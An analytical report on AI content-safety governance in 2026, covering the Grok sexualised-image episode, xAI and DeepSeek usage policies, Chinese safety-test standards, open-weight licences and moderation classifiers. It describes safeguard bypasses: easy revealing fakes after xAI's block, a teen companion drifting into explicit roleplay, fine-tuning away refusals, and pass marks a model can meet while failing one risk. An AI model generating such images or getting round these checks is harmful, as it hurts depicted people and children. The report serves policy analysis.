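A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

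Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that by 2 January the images included minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's policy. Some of the images were later removed. The French government called the sexual content "clearly illegal".

X first responded through its safety account, which warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Common Sense Media says that X and xAI also blamed "adversarial hacking" of Grok.

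On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, which suggests that many people had been making them casually because it was free and easy. But subscribers could still make them, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says xAI merely turned the problem into "a premium feature".

On 14 January, xAI said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from allowing the "editing of images of real people in revealing ...", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. The company also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

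The block was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women into other tight or revealing clothes. They also found that the separate Grok app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The day after the announcement, Common Sense Media found it "relatively easy" to get revealing fakes from a free account. Its tests ended that month, so xAI may have fixed some of these problems since.

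### How many images there were

Three groups estimated the scale. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came first, on 5 January. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published their estimates on 22 January.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
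| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 images from about 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used an AI tool. Its figure is higher partly because it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

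None of these percentages measures how many people had their photographs altered without consent. CCDH didn't look at the requests, so it counted an invented woman in a swimsuit the same way as an altered photograph of somebody's colleague, and it would also count Musk's picture of himself.

The Times's figure of 1.8 million, or 200,000 images a day, is the more cautious one. It is in line with a separate Bloomberg estimate, quoted by Common Sense Media, of nearly 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 a day.

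The number of images of children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table, which labels these images "likely" children. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that includes eighteen-year-olds and is based on age estimates from Google's Gemini.

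*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of CSAM images. That overstates CCDH's finding, which is a central estimate and includes images of children in swimwear. Some of these images would probably fall outside the US federal definition of CSAM, which requires sexually explicit conduct, but all of them appear to break xAI's broader ban on sexualising children. Common Sense Media does conclude that Grok made some images that are illegal under US law.

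X was also slow to take the pictures down. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the site. Even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its own web address.

### What the new policy added

Musk's rocket company SpaceX is now the parent company, and the current rules appear under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, is much longer than the text of January 2025:

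| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Bans sexualising or exploiting them | The same |
| Images of real people | Bans pornographic likenesses and violations of privacy or publicity rights | Adds undressing people, placing them in an intimate or sexual context, deceptive impersonation and defamatory depictions |
| Harassment | Names stalking, doxxing and defamation | The same |
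| Violence | Bans critically harming human life, or promoting it | Adds "pro-terrorist activities" |
| Cruelty to animals | No rule | Banned |
| Testing the safeguards | Needs the company's "official blessing" | Needs its official written consent |

The most important addition bans "undressing or nudifying real persons", or otherwise altering someone's image to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornographic, so under the old policy a user could have argued that editing a stranger's photo to put her in one broke no rule, unless it violated her privacy or her right to control the commercial use of her image. That argument is much harder to make under the new wording.

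The clause is one example in a rule about violating a person's privacy or publicity rights, so it probably doesn't stop a fashion model from having her own swimwear photographs edited. It also covers only "real persons", so sexual pictures of invented adults are still allowed.

The rule on children hasn't changed in substance. Unlike Anthropic's, it gives no age limit and doesn't mention fiction. The sexual story about a fourteen-year-old character probably breaks the rule, because the story sexualises a child. But the policy doesn't say that fictional children count, so a user could argue that it covers only real ones.

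SpaceXSI has also banned running websites that sell prohibited output from its models. It still promises to report suspected CSAM. In the opening line, it used to tell customers they were free to use the service "as you see fit", within limits, but it has removed that phrase.

### Bullying, and violence short of killing

The policy has no general ban on bullying or harassment. The ten jokes about a classmate's haircut aren't stalking or doxxing, and an opinion about hair isn't defamation. SpaceXSI could act against them only under one of its broad clauses. One forbids "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity" and introduces its examples with "including", so the list isn't exhaustive. Others tell users to "be a good human" and not to harm people.

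In ordinary English, a month of cruel messages to one person is abusive activity. But most of the examples in the list are crimes or serious wrongs, such as hacking, fraud and exploiting children, and lawyers usually read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it. The policy also forbids "critically" harming human life, a ban that would hardly be necessary if the general phrase already covered every harm.

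The broad clauses therefore probably cover the month of messages but not the ten jokes. A customer can't find out where between the two the company would draw the line. Anthropic's blunter rule covers too much, but a victim can at least cite it.

Neither version of the policy mentions hate speech or protected attributes. The policy treats jokes about the classmate's stammer no more severely than jokes about the haircut, and a contemptuous joke about people who stammer in general doesn't clearly break any rule. AI Forensics found that Grok had also produced Nazi propaganda. The policy requires users to obey local law, so it could cover this material in France or Germany, where the law strictly regulates its distribution. Elsewhere, the company would again have to rely on the policy's broad clauses.

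xAI's ban on "promoting critically harming human life" depends on how severe the harm is. It allows the newspaper column defending the tenant who punched his landlord, because a punch rarely threatens anyone's life. An essay praising last week's assassin may break the ban, because killing is critical harm and praising it comes close to promoting it. Read literally, the ban would also prohibit the school essays on Brutus and the Normandy landings. Anthropic's ban on promoting "any act of violence" has the same problem.

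A message threatening to punch the landlord on Friday is a difficult case for the opposite reason. The harm isn't critical and the policy doesn't name threats, so the company could prohibit the message only by treating it as illegal or abusive.

### Why the ban failed

xAI's policy was a rule for users, and its penalty was the loss of an account. By the time anyone could suspend an account, Grok had already posted the picture. Only the model's own refusal, or a filter around it, could have prevented that.

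Hash matching would have been little help because these images were new, so any filter would have had to be a classifier. Whatever checks xAI had let through a very large number of images, but one can't tell from the images alone whether a filter failed or never existed.

The January block is good evidence that better protection was feasible. Within about two weeks of the craze taking off, the company was blocking the most common kind of request on X in most cases. It could presumably have built the same block before the feature became popular.

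Grok's settings made filtering harder. Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, explains that a version of Grok's image and video generator released in July 2025 included a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content. A company that sells sexual images can't simply block anything that looks sexual. It has to work out whether the person in the picture is real and whether she is an adult, and a mistake about either can be disastrous.

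It is less clear how much the mode contributed to the sexualised images on X. Many of them came from the public Grok account, and Common Sense Media found that this account had weaker content rules than the Grok app even without the mode. The mode is better evidence of how much sexual content xAI was willing to allow than of what caused these images.

Much of the harm came from Grok publishing its images by default. With a private image generator, a user has to save a picture and choose to share it. The Grok account generated images and posted them under its own name, on a network with a vast audience, and every result showed other users what was possible. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the public nature and scale of the material set it apart. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced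 more sexualised images than that within hours, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work than still pictures.

Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports to the European Commission, and in one of them it rated the spread of CSAM on the platform a "low risk item".

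Vergnolle goes further and argues that the company removed its safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The images strongly support the claim that adequate safeguards were absent, but the claim about motive is not well supported so far. In early January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images, but this doesn't show that the company planned the increase.

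The most serious accusations against xAI come from lawsuits. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on a proposed class action from August 2026, in which a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and then trains it on them. Another complaint, which Vergnolle cites, alleges that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". The claim about training is still only an allegation, but if true, it is far worse than a missing filter, because each abusive image would help Grok make more.

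### Teenagers using Grok

xAI's policy bans sexualising children but, unlike OpenAI's, has no rules about sexual conversations with young users. Common Sense Media tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17. The website didn't check ages, and the app accepted whatever age a user entered. A fourteen-year-old who lied about their age could therefore reach companion characters designed for erotic roleplay.

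Teenagers who were honest about their age got a restricted version with one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit content. The group rated Grok an unacceptable risk. xAI's terms allow users from age 13 with a parent's permission, so not all teenage users were breaking the rules.

### Regulators in Britain and Brussels

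Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Its powers were limited because the Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with one another or search the web. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The exception is pornography, which requires age checks. X's block had not covered the standalone service either.

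On the same day, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI had processed people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards.

Ofcom's case was still open at its last update, on 14 October, and it had made no findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography. Ofcom then set aside its inquiry into X's duties on children's exposure to harmful content, to focus on whether X protected people from illegal material, including CSAM and intimate images. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

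The European Commission began a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. One question is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* notes that an official told reporters X's fixes had not convinced the Commission.

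The case was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months later. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely related to it, so X could not leave it out of its reports. Her larger worry is that if the Commission can't get a result on CSAM, where the illegality is least in doubt, it has little hope of getting one on subjects such as disinformation.

### Who is responsible in the American cases

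California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, the day of the block. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

Women who say that Grok made sexual deepfakes of them have filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. In July the judge let them stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the court later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

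xAI has meanwhile gone to court itself. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, its first lawsuit against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was at the same time facing suits that argue the opposite, that the maker of the tool is to blame.

Both could be right. A user who asks for an abuse image has broken the policy and probably the law, however the model responds. But Grok generated the images and its own account published them, so xAI, like Meta with its chatbots, can't claim that it only hosts what other people make. A win against the South Carolina man wouldn't settle whether xAI should have prevented the images, which is the question in the women's case.

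### Laws on intimate images and the tools that make them

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty was not yet in force when the Grok images spread in January. It also would not have applied to many of them, because the Act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not pictures of women in ordinary bikinis.

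Sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one, or ask for one to be created, without consent. The offence applies even to images made in the private app, where Ofcom can't act, though the police would have to find the user. The government had also announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

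Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic fake material showing a recognisable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in a sexual act, without their explicit consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, and also applies to systems that generate CSAM. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

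The EU ban also applies to general image generators such as Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. This duty applies before anyone has been harmed, which is an improvement on waiting for victims to report pictures. But the ban's wording about intimate parts, like that of the American law, leaves it unclear whether pictures of people in bikinis are covered. SpaceXSI's ban on showing real people in "an intimate or sexual context" is wider than the EU's.

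Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce its existing one. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on the new ban's first day. It is too early to judge the ban by that result, since regulators need time to act.

Minnesota's ban took effect a few months earlier, on 1 August 2026. It prohibits apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000. xAI tried to block the law in court and failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

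## DeepSeek and models that users can download

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, offers its models in two ways. People can use them through its website, app or API, where DeepSeek's terms and Chinese law both apply. They can also download some of the models and run them on their own computers, where DeepSeek can't see what they do.

### What DeepSeek's terms prohibit

DeepSeek's (2026) terms of use, updated on 27 March, put all the content rules in one list of ten items. Users may not generate content that exploits or harms minors, or anything pornographic, obscene or sexually explicit. The terms don't mention CSAM, grooming or fiction. A sexually explicit story about a child character breaks the rule on explicit content, which applies to characters of any age. If the story is only suggestive, DeepSeek would have to argue that it "exploits" minors even though no real child appears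 in it.

Another item bans content or chatbots that present the persona of a minor or aim specifically to appeal to minors. This rules out sexual roleplay with a child character, but read literally it also rules out children's bedtime stories. DeepSeek lets children use its services with a guardian's consent, but under the literal reading they apparently may not ask for such a story.

The persona rule covers anyone under 18 "or the minimum age required in your country". DeepSeek doesn't explain what the minimum age is for. If it means the age at which people may use online services alone, a seventeen-year-old persona could be allowed in some countries. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) also found DeepSeek's references to age vague. Anthropic avoids the problem by setting the age at 18 everywhere.

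DeepSeek bans content that "facilitates, promotes, incites or glorifies" violence. Anthropic's ban on glorification covers only graphic violence, so DeepSeek's wording comes closer to a ban on justifying violence. A newspaper column that admires a tenant for punching his landlord arguably glorifies violence, even if it isn't graphic. It is less clear whether the ban covers a dry essay arguing that Brutus was right to kill Caesar, because that depends on what "promotes" means. DeepSeek's list has no exception for history, education or art.

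The harassment rule covers content that "may harass, intimidate, threaten, harm, hurt, scare, distress, embarrass or upset another". This is broad enough to ban the ten jokes about a classmate's haircut, but also ordinary writing such as most best man's speeches, ghost stories that scare people and polite letters telling tenants that their rent is going up. Like Google's ban on insults, the rule can work only if the company enforces it selectively. A separate item bans discrimination, including by disability, which covers the jokes about the classmate's stammer.

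DeepSeek reserves the right to filter what users do and to keep databases of the features of illegal content. Its penalties range from a warning to closing the account and barring the user from registering again. It also promises to keep records of suspected illegal activity and report it to the "competent authorities", which it doesn't name. That promise covers any crime, so it could include a threat to assault someone, whereas Anthropic promises reports only in child sexual abuse cases.

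DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) describes the API as "neutral, basic model technology services" and makes developers responsible for managing their users' behaviour and ensuring they follow these rules. DeepSeek can suspend a developer without notice if it believes one of the developer's users may have broken the terms. OpenAI usually gives the developer a chance to deal with the user first.

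### The Chinese rules behind the terms

Chinese law starts from the position that a company offering a chatbot to the public is responsible for what it produces. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the government issued in July 2023, apply to services that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 9, which the Library of Congress (2023) quotes in translation, providers take responsibility "as a producer of online information content". In the American lawsuits over Grok, courts have yet to decide how far xAI is responsible for pictures that users requested. By calling its API neutral, DeepSeek seems to be trying to pass responsibility for its model's output to whoever builds the app.

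Article 9 also requires providers to make service agreements with registered users. An earlier draft of the Measures required providers to ask users for their real identities, but the government dropped that requirement.

A national standard turns these general duties into a list of risks and a set of tests. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the text, which took effect on 1 November 2025. A DeepSeek company helped to draft it, as did Alibaba's cloud business, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups:

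| Group | Number of risks | Risks closest to the three bans | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | None | 20 |
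| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health; defamation; unauthorised use of a person's likeness; invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | None | 20 |

The standard lists promoting violence in the same item as obscenity and pornography, and puts that item in the same group as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. It therefore treats promoting violence mainly as an offence against public values. Harm to a particular person falls under a different group, for which the standard requires fewer test questions.

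The list has no separate item for harassment. The jokes about the stammer could count as discrimination based on health, but the jokes about the haircut would be covered only if they endangered the classmate's mental health or damaged his reputation. The list also has no separate item for sexual content involving children, so CSAM has to fall under pornography or "other content prohibited by laws". The standard does require providers to let guardians limit the time minors spend on services suitable for them, and to keep minors off services that aren't.

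### What a model has to score

The standard describes three tests, each with its own bank of questions:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

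The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model that refused every question about Chinese politics could fail.

These are much more specific than anything in Google's model card, which doesn't give its child-safety thresholds. But the pass marks combine all the risks into one score, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions for the first test, including the minimum of 50 on violence, obscenity and pornography. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these, and a model that gave a prohibited answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The second test has the same weakness. If a provider writes the minimum of 20 questions on this risk,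 a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96% of the sample.

None of those questions has to be about children, so a pass isn't good evidence that a model refuses to sexualise them unless the provider goes well beyond the minimum.

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw answers, and other safeguards may catch some of the failures. Providers must check what users type, with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers, and must suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal material. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly. Keywords are a poor way to detect justifications of violence, since a history of an assassination and a defence of it will use many of the same words.

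The standard is also fairly lenient about training data. A provider must reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter the data it collects from the others. In a manual check of at least 4,000 filtered items, at least 96% must be clean. That threshold may be reasonable for insults, but it is far too loose for abuse images, which OpenAI tries to remove completely.

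CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) interprets the standards as a response to leaders' concern that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standards' list of risks supports this interpretation, since it has separate items for subverting the state, separatism and harming the national image but none for children. CSET also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

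### What a licence can and can't do

When a company lets people download a model, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an account.

The Chinese standard has rules for models that run on a user's device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, check the model's output against keyword lists and keep safety logs that the device can upload. This could work on a phone whose maker controls the software. But someone who downloads only the weights does not need to install these controls, and the standard applies to companies that serve the public, not to private users.

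DeepSeek's terms of use don't help here either, because they cover its websites, apps and API. The only rules DeepSeek can set for a downloaded model are in its licence, and licences differ a great deal:

| Model | Licence | List of prohibited uses |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 | Meta's own | Yes, in a separate use policy |
| Some DeepSeek models | DeepSeek's own | Yes, in an attachment |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None |
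| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral | Apache 2.0 | None |

Meta's licence makes its use policy part of the contract, as an extract in ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License* shows. DeepSeek has done much the same with some models. The Day After AI's *What You Need to Know About DeepSeek AI’s License and Its Restrictions* describes an attachment that bans child exploitation, discrimination and "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements". Local regulators determine what the last phrase means, so the same essay could break the licence in one country but not in another. ConductAtlas also recorded a clause in a DeepSeek licence that bans exploiting or harming minors "in any way", or attempting to do so.

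According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a guide for businesses by the law firm Ropes & Gray, DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, under the MIT licence. This licence lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence has a few more conditions, but it doesn't restrict what people use a model for. Alibaba and Mistral have released other models under stricter licences, so users have to check each model's licence.

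Someone who asks Llama 3 for the sexual story about a fourteen-year-old on their own computer breaks a contract with Meta, while someone who asks R1 on theirs breaks no licence. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Meta doesn't receive the request, so it can't warn the user, and there is no account to close. If Meta found out some other way, it could end the user's permission or sue, but it couldn't take back the copy. Both users may still be committing a crime, for example in Canada.

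The choice of training data and the model's training to refuse are the only safeguards of a hosted service that are certain to remain when a user downloads the model. Users can make the model less likely to refuse by training it further.

A list of prohibited uses probably has more effect on companies than on people who are already breaking the law. A business that openly sold a harassment tool built on Llama would be easy to find and would have customers and money to lose. Someone already risking prison to make abuse images is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

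### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them, has tracked AI-made material since 2023. In October 2026 it announced that it had found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512, which means the monthly average almost tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and sex.

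Videos increased even faster. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (March 2026) counted 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF put 65% of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year. The March figures imply 4,586 images for 2025, slightly more than the October total, but the difference is too small to affect the trend.

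These figures count only the material the IWF found. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* points out that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so some of the increase could come from better searching. But analysts can't see material that offenders keep offline or share through encrypted networks, so the real total is almost certainly higher. AI-made material is still a small share of all the abuse material the IWF deals with.

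The IWF calls open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. These models run on the offender's own computer, usually with no moderation and nobody to detect the abuse. The IWF bases this mainly on its analysts' experience rather than on measurements of which model made each image. Its claim is about image and video generators, whereas the licences in the table above cover models that write text.

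Analysts have also seen offenders warn one another not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use these services. This is fairly good evidence that monitoring by providers deters careful offenders, though it also seems to push them toward models that nobody monitors. Monitoring didn't deter the many people who used Grok to make sexualised images on X in January.

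### What developers and hosting sites can still do

Developers have to do most of their safety work before they release the weights. Filtering the training data is the most durable measure because it affects what the model learns. But the IWF explains that a model that has learned about children and sexual activity separately can combine the two unless it has effective safeguards. A developer who wants more protection therefore has to consider removing adult sexual content as well, which would make the model worse at some legitimate artistic and medical work.

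Even careful filtering can't stop offenders from adding the excluded material later. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 customised models, some of which imitated identified victims of abuse.

Developers can also have a model tested before release. The British government has moved to let approved bodies, including the IWF, test whether models can produce abuse material. The US ban on creating CSAM has no exception for testers. Testing a downloadable model is much more useful before release, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas it can fix a hosted model at any time.

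Sites that host models can refuse or remove those built to produce abuse material. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find but doesn't affect existing copies. The IWF describes the small files that customise a model as highly resilient to removal, because people can share them privately and use them offline. A site will therefore achieve more by checking models before publishing them than by waiting for complaints.

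Criminal law can reach people whom a licence can't. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) expected a British bill to become law within weeks. The bill would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The European Union was negotiating a similar offence. The United States had no federal law explicitly against such generators, but prosecutors could charge someone who used one to produce illegal images.

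## Moderation tools: how written categories become scores

A business that runs a downloaded model has to do the filtering that a hosted service would otherwise do. Many businesses that use a hosted model also want their own filter, because a homework app and a crime-fiction app need different rules. Several companies therefore offer moderation tools, which score a text for each kind of harm on a list.

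OpenAI and Mistral run their moderation tools as online services, and Microsoft sells one called Azure AI Content Safety. Meta's Llama Guard is a model that developers download and run themselves. Its categories closely follow the list of hazards in AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons made for testing chatbots.

### From labelled examples to a blocked message

To build a classifier, a company defines each category, has people label example texts, and trains a model to predict the labels. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of expert labels, synthetic examples, and real text with identifying details removed.

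Classifiers can learn to treat the name of an ethnic group as a sign of hate, because hateful texts mention such groups so often. Some of the synthetic examples correct this mistake. To make them, OpenAI took insulting sentence templates and filled the gap with either a group of people, for examples of hate, or an object such as a black blanket, for examples of safe text. Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised an earlier model's average accuracy score on hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

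When an app sends a text to the current tool, it gets back a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. The score measures the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in the category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is correct, but few film sites would want to remove the picture. In its documentation, OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, which might be to block a message, send it to a reviewer or do nothing.

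In an example from Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a developer sets a threshold of 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. A message scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, so Mistral blocks it before it reaches the model. If the developer had set the sexual content threshold at 0.5, the same message would have gone through.

These thresholds can go out of date because OpenAI and Mistral plan to keep improving the models behind their tools. Both warn that developers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate. An app's rules could become stricter or looser without its developers changing them.

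Microsoft's tool measures severity instead of confidence. It grades text from 0 to 7, and Microsoft can merge neighbouring grades into four levels called safe, low, medium and high. A developer chooses the level at which filtering starts. The "Low" setting catches the most text because it flags everything from low severity upward, but Microsoft's documentation calls it the least restrictive.

### Five lists side by side

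The lists differ most on harassment. Of these lists, only OpenAI's has a separate category for it, although Google's Gemini filters have one too. The quotations in the table come from the companies' current documentation, but the last two rows are paraphrases.

| List | Child sexual content | Violence | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Sexual content that includes an individual who is under 18 years old" | Content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" | "harassing language towards any target" |
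| Microsoft | Part of the sexual category, which names "child grooming" | Language about "physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage, or kill" | Part of the hate category, with bullying also under violence and self-harm |
| Mistral | No separate category | Content that "describes, glorifies, incites, or threatens physical violence" | Part of the hate category, and only when based on a protected attribute |
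| Llama Guard 4 | Describing, enabling or endorsing the sexual abuse of children | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing violent crimes | No general category |
| AILuminate | Much the same as Llama Guard | Much the same as Llama Guard | No general category |

Mistral's lack of a separate child category matters most for apps that allow adult content. If a company switches off Mistral's sexual category so that users of its adult romance-writing app can write explicit scenes, it has no score left to catch the sexual story about a fourteen-year-old character. With OpenAI's tool, the company could ignore the general sexual score and still act on the one for minors.

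Microsoft's tool falls in between. Any reference to underage sex belongs at the high level, so an app can block such references while allowing medium content. But detailed descriptions of sex between adults also belong at the high level, so a developer who wanted to allow those would have to allow both or find another way to separate them.

OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. The company has a separate classifier for abuse images and tells developers never to send suspected abuse material to the general tool.

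### Three harmless texts

The table shows how the written definitions, read literally, apply to three ordinary texts: an essay arguing that Brutus was right to kill Caesar, a message telling a colleague that everyone in the office despises him, and a parent's question about how to recognise grooming. A classifier may score a text differently because it was trained on labelled examples, which the definitions only summarise.

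| List | Essay defending Brutus | Message to the colleague | Parent's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Violence, if it depicts the killing | Harassment | Nothing fits |
| Microsoft | Violence, low or medium | Hate, low or medium | Sexual, but at the safe level |
| Mistral | Violence, and possibly crime | Nothing fits | Possibly crime |
| Llama Guard 4 | Violent crimes, because it endorses a murder | Nothing fits | Nothing fits |
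| AILuminate | Violent crimes, for the same reason | Nothing fits | Nothing fits |

#### The essay

OpenAI's violence category covers what a text depicts, so the essay's argument doesn't affect its score. An encyclopedia entry on Caesar's murder that describes the same stab wounds should get about the same score. OpenAI's definition used to cover content that promotes or glorifies violence, which would have included an admiring essay but not the encyclopedia entry. The score is now little help to a developer who wants to filter justifications of violence.

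Mistral's definition includes both describing and glorifying violence. The essay and the encyclopedia entry could both qualify, for different reasons, and the developer couldn't tell from the single score which reason applied.

Microsoft's list is the only one of the five that grades a text by how far it approves of violence. It puts "opinionated views on violence" at the low level, texts that "depict perpetrators in a positive light" at medium, and praise for killings that are part of terrorist activity at high. The Brutus essay gives an opinion about violence and also flatters Brutus, so it could be low or medium. An app that filters from medium upward might block one student's essay on Brutus and allow another's.

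The newspaper column arguing that the landlord deserved to be punched fits few of the companies' usage policies, but it clearly fits Microsoft's medium level, which includes texts that "put the victim at fault".

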